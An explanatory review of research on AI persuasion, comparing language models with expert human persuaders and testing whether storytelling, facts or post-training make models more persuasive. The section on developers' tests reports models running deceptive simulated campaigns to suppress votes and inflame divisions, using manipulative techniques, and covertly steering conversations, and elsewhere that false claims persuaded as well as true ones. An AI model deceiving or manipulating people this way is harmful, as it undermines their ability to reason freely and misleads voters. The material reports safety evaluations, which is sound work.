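# How persuasive language models are, and whether better storytelling would make them more so

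## What persuasion and storytelling mean here, and how each is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. Most recent research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Marketers and political campaigns already use them to write messages and hold conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the leading models now change opinions in text conversation more than elite competitive debaters do. People used stories to change minds long before AI, and models can write stories too. Whether models would persuade more people if they told better stories is an open question. The terms used to discuss it come from persuasion experiments and the study of narrative.

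### Language models, prompts and post-training

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to shape how it answers, a stage called post-training. The model writes a reply by making one prediction after another. A prompt is the text that someone gives to the finished model. It may include instructions that the person chatting with the model never sees.

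Prompts and post-training can both make a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 19 models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. They drew each prompt at random from a set of eight. The plainest told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, while others asked it to supply facts and evidence, or to share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative. They also tried two kinds of post-training. In one, they trained a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the most promising of at least twelve draft replies at every turn.

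### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt, fair or unfair, to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates fair attempts from unfair ones. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion, which takes options away, is a separate category.

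In practice the border is hard to find. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, gives the example of a speaker who presents only the facts that help their case, which could fall on either side. Stories are also hard to classify, because the definition of manipulation proposed in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) would also cover a harmless story that plays on the emotions.

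Most experiments count any shift in opinion, whether honest argument or manipulation caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have encountered both honest arguments and manipulative cues in the same chat.

### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

Suppose a county plans to close the night ferry to a small island, and someone wants voters to oppose the closure. A voter might come to believe that the ferry carries patients to hospital (a change in belief), go from indifference to wanting the ferry kept (attitude), decide to sign a petition (intention), or sign it (behaviour).

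Researchers do not always distinguish belief from attitude. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, use "belief" for a kind of rating that other teams call an attitude. Researchers are usually stricter about what counts as behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked participants whether they wanted to sign a real petition. It counted them as having signed only if they said yes, went on to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and pressed a button.

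Some studies use a weaker measure, asking people how persuasive they find a message. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate the real effect.

### How an experiment yields an effect size

To test a model's case for the ferry, researchers might recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign each to one of two groups. The treated group chats with a model that argues for keeping the ferry. The control group chats with a model about something neutral, as in the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Everyone then rates the statement "The county should keep the night ferry" from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). The control group might average 50 and the treated group 60.

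*Persuasive effect = treated average − control average = 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points (pp)*

Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything except the conversation, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Without a control group, the researchers could not tell the model's influence from a change that would have happened anyway, say because the ferry was in the news that week.

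An average effect of 10 pp could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest did not move. For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect is instead the difference between the percentages of each group that did something. If 30% of the control group sign a petition and 42% of the treated group do, the effect is 12 pp.

Percentage points are also easy to confuse with per cent. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.94 percentage points more than a static 200-word message did. Expressed as a relative increase, the same difference is 41%, which sounds far larger.

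Many studies use a five-point or seven-point scale instead of 0 to 100. To compare them, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's ratings vary. Suppose the ferry ratings have an SD of 25. If they follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within 25 points of the average. The ten-point effect is then 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD. If people agreed more and the SD were only 10, the same ten points would be a full SD. This ratio is called Cohen's *d*. Hölbling and colleagues report Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

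The meaning of a measured persuasive effect depends on the control group. In the Google DeepMind study, the control group read information cards that already favoured one side, so the study measured how much conversation adds to one-sided reading. That effect should be smaller than one measured against neutral chat.

### A short story and how to measure it

A persuader can argue for the ferry by telling a story or by listing facts: the island has no doctor, the ferry carried 41 patients last year, and the closure would save little money. Researchers can check claims like these. Information density is the number of such claims a persuader makes in one conversation.

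> Ines runs the night ferry to an island that has no doctor. The county will close the service at the end of the month. One foggy evening her father, who never learned to swim, collapses at home on the island. Ines fetches him and heads for the mainland. Halfway across, the engine dies. She mends the fuel line by torchlight and gets him to the hospital just in time.

This is a narrative, which *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) defines as a connected series of events. Narratives usually have characters, time and cause. Here, things happen to Ines and her father in order, and one leads to another. The list of facts supports the same conclusion without these elements.

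**Coherence** means that a story's facts, characters, causes and times agree from beginning to end. The story would lose coherence if the father swam ashore in the last line. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) sets out a strict test for such errors. The text must have established a fact, a later passage must contradict it about the same person and time, and nothing in between may reconcile the two. If a sentence in between mentioned that the father had taken swimming lessons, the ending would not count as an error.

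*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts contradictions into five kinds: plot and timeline, character, the story's world, factual detail, and style. A doctor's surgery on the island would contradict the story's world, changing Ines's name to Irene would be an error of factual detail, and a slip from "she" to "I" would be an error of style. The paper counts errors per 10,000 words so that stories don't score worse just for being long. Two contradictions in 8,000 words would score 2.5.

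**A story arc** is how the characters' fortunes, and what they stand to lose, change over the story. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses seven arcs, adapted from a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. The ferry story is close to "man in a hole", in which someone meets a crisis and finds a way out.

Tian and colleagues also asked trained readers to mark up to five turning points in each story: an opportunity, a change of plans, a point of no return, a major setback and a climax. They recorded the position of each as a fraction of the story's length. Ines's major setback, the engine failure, comes in the fifth of six sentences, so its position is 0.83.

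**Narrative tension** is the reader's sustained uncertainty about how things will turn out. It depends heavily on how the story is told. Adding the opening line "This is how Ines saved her father" would remove most of the tension without changing the events or the arc. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) uses the standard terms for this difference, *fabula* for the events in order and *discourse* for the way a text presents them. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension by how unpredictable the ending still is at each sentence.

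Liu and colleagues argue for separate measures like these instead of a single quality score. The altered ferry story supports their argument because it is coherent but rather dull.

### What happens in the reader

Transportation is a reader's absorption in a story. Green and Appel describe it as a state in which attention, emotion and mental imagery concentrate on the story's events. Researchers usually measure it with the Transportation Scale, a questionnaire that Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published in 2000. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Appel, Gnambs and colleagues shortened the questionnaire to six statements in *The Transportation Scale*. These include "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended."

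One of the stories that Appel and colleagues used, a text of under 1,000 words about the killing of a child in a shopping mall, averaged 4.18 on the full scale, with an SD of 1.01. A rewrite that raised the average to about 4.7 would have an effect of half an SD. Scores fall when researchers shuffle the parts of a story at random, so the scale does respond to how well a text works as a story. The scale's weakness is that people fill it in afterwards, from memory, and may misjudge their own experience.

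Identification is narrower than transportation. It means temporarily taking on a character's point of view and goals, so that the reader wants the engine to start because Ines does. The two often occur together, but one can increase without the other. Green and Appel cite an analysis of 16 health studies in which first-person stories produced more identification than third-person stories, with no reliable difference in transportation.

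Counterarguing is thinking up objections to a message while receiving it. A voter who reads the list of facts may object that a helicopter would be quicker, but may not think of that objection while absorbed in the story of the fog and the dead engine.

### From a model's skill to a reader's action

If better storytelling is to make models more persuasive by absorbing readers, four links have to hold:

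*the model's skill → a better story → an absorbed reader → a changed belief → an action*

Any one of these can fail even when the others succeed. A model may learn to write better sentences and still fail to keep a plot coherent over fifty pages. A reader may be too distracted to become absorbed in a good story. In one experiment that Green and Appel describe, people told to look for language too hard for a nine-year-old were less absorbed than people who simply read the same text. Knowing who wrote a story may also affect how readers respond to it. Researchers test this by telling some readers that AI wrote a text and comparing their responses with those of other readers. The difference is called the label effect.

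An absorbed reader may also draw the wrong lesson, for example that Ines should have serviced her engine. And a reader who changes their mind may not act on it. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of a persuasive conversation and found almost no correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They tested conversations rather than stories, but the same gap between opinion and action applies to both.

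Even when every link holds, the effect shrinks from one link to the next. If, to use invented figures, better writing raises transportation by 0.5 SD and each SD of transportation raises agreement by 0.2 SD, then better writing raises agreement by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 SD, or 2.5 pp on the ferry question. This calculation leaves out the other ways a story can change opinions. For example, Green and Appel note that when characters state arguments outright, readers may simply weigh them as they would anywhere else.

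Research findings point towards three views of what better storytelling would add to a model's persuasiveness. The first is that models persuade mainly by supplying facts, so better stories would add little. The second is that stories lower people's resistance in a way that arguments do not, so a model with real narrative skill would be much more persuasive. The third is that the difficulty of reaching people and holding their attention outside a paid study limits persuasion. Field experiments such as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) lend support to this view. "Stealth" here means that the persuasion was slipped into ordinary chatbot use without the user's knowledge.

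## How persuasive current models are compared with people

Comparisons of AI and human persuaders from 2023 to 2025 mostly found them about equal. A 2023 meta-analysis, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite in their study of expert persuaders, found that AI systems were as persuasive as people on average. In 2021, an AI debating system had failed to match the rhetoric of professional debaters. Some later studies of large language models found that model-written messages did as well as human ones or better, and others found that they did worse. In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues pooled the results of the seven studies that met their criteria, which had 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between models and people was *g* = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25, as in the ferry example, 0.02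 SD is half a point.

That average comes mostly from old models and short messages. The search ended in May 2025. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model in any of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven comparisons the participants read a single text of under 500 words, so the model could not answer objections.

The studies also disagreed with one another, and about 76% of the variation in their results reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues looked for the cause but found no significant effect of model, topic or format alone. When they analysed all three together, models did almost half an SD better against people in conversation than in one-off messages. This analysis is fragile because it rests on only twelve results. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

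### The first signs of an advantage in conversation

Two of the seven studies had already found that models could be more persuasive than people in live conversation. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 was more likely than a human partner to increase agreement. The researchers tested GPT-4 both with and without personal information about the participant.

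The other study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), gave people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

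Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. A persuader with no influence would score about 50%, because the quiz taker's own knowledge helps when the persuader argues for the right answer and hurts equally when the persuader argues for a wrong one. Claude's lead over human persuaders was 3.5 percentage points when arguing for right answers and 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones. Quiz takers still usually rejected the wrong answers, choosing them 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human persuader. Claude's influence weakened during the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence did not.

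The human persuaders in this experiment had a reason to try hard, but no particular skill or training. A talented or practised persuader might have done better.

### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that possibility in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In all, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals. Participants rated a proposal on three 0 to 100 scales, chatted with a partner, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and the partner's reply. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. The chat platform blocked copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not use AI-written text.

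The six AI models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the opinion experiments, all six were instructed to persuade by supplying information, which had worked best of the eight prompts in the 2025 experiments.

The first human group was 132 members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth received an extra £10. To find more talented amateurs, the researchers had already run a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 persuasive conversations over three weeks. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to compete with the AI, and 87 took part.

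The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals they expected to argue best, and the other human groups argued the same ones. They had three weeks' notice, about eight paid hours of research, and around five practice conversations. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week ahead.

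The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so a debater who moved opinion half as far as the AI would earn £7.50. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50 per conversation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
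|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are relative to a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o. The AI moved opinion by about 13 percentage points, more than one and a half times as far as the debaters did. The debaters had nearly twice the effect of the untrained public, so skill and preparation clearly made people more persuasive.

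An average can hide a few very persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 pp, 4 pp below the AI. The researchers adjusted these estimates towards the group average because each person held too few conversations for a precise figure. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

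The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Its advantage was larger among those who disagreed at the start, perhaps partly because their views could shift further towards support. Of those who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. A friend or a family doctor might have an influence over someone that no stranger, human or machine, has. The experiments also did not include salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

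### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the model

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. First they invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 returned. Over two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their earlier conversations, see how far each had shifted the other person's opinion, and ask what the AI would have written at any point.

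The debaters did change how they argued. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. Against the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 4.1 pp, compared with 6.0 pp before coaching. (The table's smaller figure of 4.6 pp for uncoached debaters comes from an analysis that pools all three opinion experiments.)

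The second approach was to hold the AI to human length and speed. In the first experiment, human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words and answered almost at once. The researchers had a constrained version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words.

The constrained AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The same models without the limits were 4.2 pp more persuasive. Conversation length does not explain this increase, because people stayed for about six and a half turns with either version.

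The AI's advantage therefore depends on how much it can write in a short time. At a human pace, it was about as persuasive as a very well-prepared champion debater and still more persuasive than the other groups in the experiments.

### What the extra words contained

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the extra words mattered because they carried more factual claims. An automated system found about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation from the unconstrained AI and about 12 from the constrained AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, with claims measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The fit was about as close among the human groups alone. When the researchers considered claims and words together, the number of claims predicted persuasive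 effect better than the number of words.

Participants' ratings of their partners support this explanation. When the AI's messages were slowed and shortened, its ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people learned fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while its ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only six or seven. People found the constrained AI more human, but that did not make up for the lost information.

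The evidence still has gaps, because nobody randomly varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A model limited to 55 words has less room for facts, but also for examples, explanations or a story, and a long pause gives the reader time to think of objections. The debaters' 54% increase was 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made about three per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards. They tied with a constrained AI that made about 12, so either their claims were better chosen or something else in their messages was persuasive.

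Even if the number of claims matters, the reason is unclear. Each claim might add a little to the persuasive effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining them. The last explanation fits the finding that false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to the feeling that the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

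Liu, Salvi and colleagues had instead suggested that Claude succeeded in the quiz because it wrote with more conviction than people did. In the later experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders but also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead. Conviction may matter more in a quiz, where people are often unsure of the answer, than in an argument about policy.

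### Stories, values and listening

In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts, and they were 6.0 percentage points less persuasive than the AI's.

This is the study's most direct evidence on storytelling, and it counts against the idea that people lost because they neglected to tell stories. The evidence is weak, though, because it relies on the persuaders' own reports of what they did and groups stories with two other techniques. Persuaders also chose their approach, so someone might have told a story because the conversation was already going badly.

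The experiments never tested a fully developed story from either side. A coached debater who wrote the group's average of 59 words per message, over its average of 4.7 turns, produced fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation, with interruptions, which left little room for a story. The unconstrained AI wrote nearly 2,000 words, but it was instructed to provide information.

### Raising money for charity

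The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had performed best in the earlier experiments. After talking with a canvasser or the model, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

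The researchers told the model to focus on the concrete results of a donation, an approach that had worked in earlier research on political action, including petition signing. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points (pp) of the bonus, and the AI by 21.3 pp. The AI therefore outperformed the canvassers by 14.7 pp (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), or nearly 15 pence per person. It persuaded more people to give something (by 6.0 pp), and those who gave also gave more.

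Participants also rated their partners on seven things that might lead someone to donate, including stirring emotions and giving information about the charity's impact. The AI scored higher on all seven, with its largest lead on helping people form a definite plan to give. Such uniform results may mean only that people who felt persuaded rated everything about their partner more highly.

The outcome was a real decision, which is stronger evidence than a rating on a scale. But giving away part of an unexpected £1 that they had only just received was easier for participants than signing up for a monthly payment would be. Canvassers might also do better in person, where they can build rapport. But the researchers cite experiments in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled listening added nothing to the persuasive effect of video conversations.

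### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same policies a second time, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the conversations followed up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 pp.

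Most of the change had therefore disappeared. The part that remained is some evidence that participants weren't only trying to please the researchers, because people doing that would probably not have kept up a changed answer for months. Hackenburg and colleagues also considered whether long, fast messages work by leaving readers no time to counterargue. If so, the AI's effect should have shrunk more quickly than the human one, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster. But the AI kept 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders kept 5%.

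The charity experiment found no lasting effect on donations. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1. Neither those who had spoken to the AI nor those who had spoken to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

A single conversation has a large effect that day and a small one by the following year. How much this matters outside a study depends partly on whether people have such conversations repeatedly. The experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

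### What developers' own tests add

AI companies also test their models for persuasion, usually to decide whether a new one is safe to release. In an early test, Anthropic compared arguments written by people and by models on 56 claims about emerging policy issues. It chose topics with little public debate because it expected opinions on them to shift more easily. More recent tests measure different things, and three of them do not compare models with human persuaders.

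xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the results of a game in which the model must lead another model into saying a secret word without using the word itself. It has 15 turns, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, fewer than the 13% of its predecessor, Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. Yet Grok 4.20 was one of the six models in the experiments with expert persuaders. The game tests whether a model can steer a conversation covertly, which has little to do with making a strong case on a policy.

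In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 participants either chatted with a model or read cards containing common arguments. The model had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. On most measures of belief and behaviour, Gemini 3 Pro influenced participants more than the cards did. It used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also in the expert experiments, but was not significantly more effective. A newer model is therefore not always more persuasive, or at least not by enough for a study of this size to detect.

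The most recent of these tests is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that it released in September. Anthropic had the model run two deceptive campaigns on simulated social media, one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and the other to inflame social divisions. Each campaign lasted several weeks and included obstacles such as account bans. Anthropic used a variant with less safety training because the standard model refused the task.

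The variant scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two campaigns, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. The new scores suggested that the variant might have crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. To cross it, a model must run such operations almost without human help and build and exploit people's trust. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and copies of Claude had played the campaigns' targets. It is developing a more realistic test.

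## The view that facts persuade and storytelling adds little

On this view, people change their minds when they learn something relevant that they did not know, and a story is a slow way of telling them. A voter who reads the list of facts about the night ferry learns that the island has no doctor and that the boat carried 41 patients last year. The story of Ines and her father takes longer to read and describes a single rescue, which might be rare, so a voter trying to judge the closure learns less from it.

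Political scientists disagree about whether people respond to facts in this way. Theories of politically motivated reasoning predict that people will resist evidence against their own side, so a persuader should appeal to their identity, values or feelings, perhaps with a story. According to the rival account, new information moves most people in the direction it points, whatever they believed before. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other in their 2025 experiments by having models use the techniques that supporters of each recommend.

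### The eight prompts

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, and covered 707 political issues, from high-speed rail to police use of facial recognition. Conversations could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

The basic prompt instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt instructed it to lead with its strongest evidence, favour facts the person was unlikely to know, and build a logical case instead of an emotional one. The debate prompt called for many different arguments and a rebuttal of every objection, and the norms prompt called for showing that other people agreed. Under the moral reframing prompt, the model tied the policy to the participant's own values. Deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning,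 meant drawing out the participant's views before offering any arguments. A mixed prompt described all six special strategies, including storytelling, and let the model choose among them.

The storytelling prompt instructed the model to open with a brief personal story, with specific, emotional details, about someone it had recently spoken to online. The model also had to use conflict, resolution and transformation, include relevant facts, invite the participant to share their own experiences, and end with a story about positive change to come. To argue for the ferry, it might have described a woman who wrote to it last week about the night the boat saved her father, and then mentioned the 41 patients.

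| Prompt | Effect relative to basic prompt, all experiments (pp) | Effect relative to basic prompt, third experiment (pp) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
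| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 pp compared with the control group, 27% more than the basic prompt, which moved it by 8.34 pp. The storytelling prompt also moved opinion, by about 8.3 pp, but did no better than the basic prompt. Its estimated advantage was −0.02 pp, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.43.

The average combines four sets of conversations, two from the first experiment and one from each of the others. The storytelling estimates were −0.64, +0.75, +0.32 and −0.80 pp, none clearly different from zero. The lowest came from the third experiment, which used only commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so there was no sign that more capable models used the instruction better. The storytelling prompt also did not lengthen conversations with the three OpenAI models in that experiment. Participants sent an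 average of 5.6 messages under that prompt and 5.8 under the basic one.

The models seem to have followed their instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how strongly each of 1,000 conversations used each strategy, and under every prompt the assigned strategy scored highest. They warn that no human checked these ratings. Such a rating can also show that a conversation contains a story without showing whether the story was any good.

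### Counting the claims

To find out why some prompts worked better, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim the models made, 466,769 in all. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their average count had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's.

The researchers compared prompts rather than individual conversations because prompts were assigned to participants' models at random. A curious participant might both draw out more facts and be readier to change their mind, which could bias a comparison of conversations. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 pp of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38), or about 3 pp for ten claims. The correlation between a prompt's information density and its persuasive effect was 0.77, but this estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight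 prompts.

A second analysis covered every combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation in the experiments. The researchers used a statistical model to predict the average number of claims for each combination, then tested how well those predictions accounted for people's opinions. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation that the combinations could explain, and 75% for models post-trained by commercial developers.

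Participants' own impressions fit this pattern, since the prompts that led more people to agree with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" were also more persuasive. These impressions matter because an automated counter might overcount the facts in text written in an authoritative style.

The information prompt increased both persuasiveness and the number of claims more for the two most persuasive models, GPT-4.5 and a newer version of GPT-4o, than for an older version of GPT-4o. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 made about 22 claims per conversation under the information prompt and 8 under the other prompts, and its persuasive effect rose from 10.5 to 15.5 pp. The older GPT-4o went from 3 claims to 11, and its effect rose only from 8.5 to 10.4 pp. In later experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found the same link between claims and persuasion when people did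 the persuading. The AI was no longer more persuasive than the debaters when it had to write briefly and slowly.

### Model size, post-training and personal details

The effects of training compute and post-training also count against the idea that a model's persuasiveness depends mainly on psychological finesse. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra 1.59 percentage points of persuasion. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o released in August 2024 and March 2025, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points, which the researchers estimated was more than a hundredfold increase in compute would add.

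Their own post-training had mixed results. Training models to imitate successful earlier conversations had no clear effect on persuasion (+0.26 pp). Having a second model pick the most promising of several draft replies added 2.32 pp for open models, which anyone can modify. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 5.9 to 9.0 pp (a 51% increase), about the same as the older GPT-4o. Nobody told the second model to look for facts, but the replies it chose contained an average of 1.15 more claims per conversation.

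Personalisation added only 0.43 pp on average, and no version added as much as 1 pp. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also their age, gender, education and politics. If information moves most people by similar amounts, as the rival account holds, there is little to gain from tailoring it. The finding also gives some reason to doubt that machine-written stories would persuade more if each reader got a hero who resembles them, although the experiments did not test such stories.

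Finally, the researchers estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining everything that worked. They selected the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the policy at the start. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, compared with 5.6 across the experiments.

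### Elections and conspiracy theories

Facts ought to sway people's choice of candidate less easily than their view of a policy, because many voters identify with a party. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements usually do. The researchers also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points after a model argued for the measure, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

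Lin and colleagues found that the models relied on relevant facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. On its own, this shows only which strategies the models used. Stronger evidence is that the models' persuasive power fell by more than half when the researchers barred them from using facts and evidence, as PsyPost reports.

This is close to a direct test of the facts view, because it removes the supposed cause, and the effect shrinks. But facts do not explain the persuasion that remains. A persuader who cannot answer a simple question, such as how many patients the ferry carries, may also seem evasive, so the ban could have reduced persuasion by more than the loss of information alone would. Removing facts from a conversation is also different from replacing them with a well-made story.

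In these experiments, plain argument changed participants' preferences even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Supporters of storytelling argue that a story helps in this situation because it can get past the guard people put up against open persuasion, but these participants had every reason to be on guard and were persuaded by plain argument.

Conspiracy theories are another hard case, since believers have often already heard and dismissed the official evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a model weakened such beliefs and that the change lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues cite that study to support the idea that facts can persuade people even when the facts conflict with their identity or outlook.

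### A study in which conversation did not help

Argyle, Busby and colleagues got a different result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes their experiment. Some participants read a single message, while others had a six-turn chat with a model that either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which questions lead people to voice their own reasons for changing. Neither kind of chat changed policy attitudes more than one generic message did, so they found no benefit from conversation or from adapting to the individual.

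Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that conversation beat a 200-word message by 2.9 pp with GPT-4o and by 3.6 pp with GPT-4.5. They note that the studies without such an advantage were smaller, and a small study can easily miss a difference of three points. The two sets of results are also closer than they first appear, because the static messages alone moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 pp, about two thirds as much as the conversations did.

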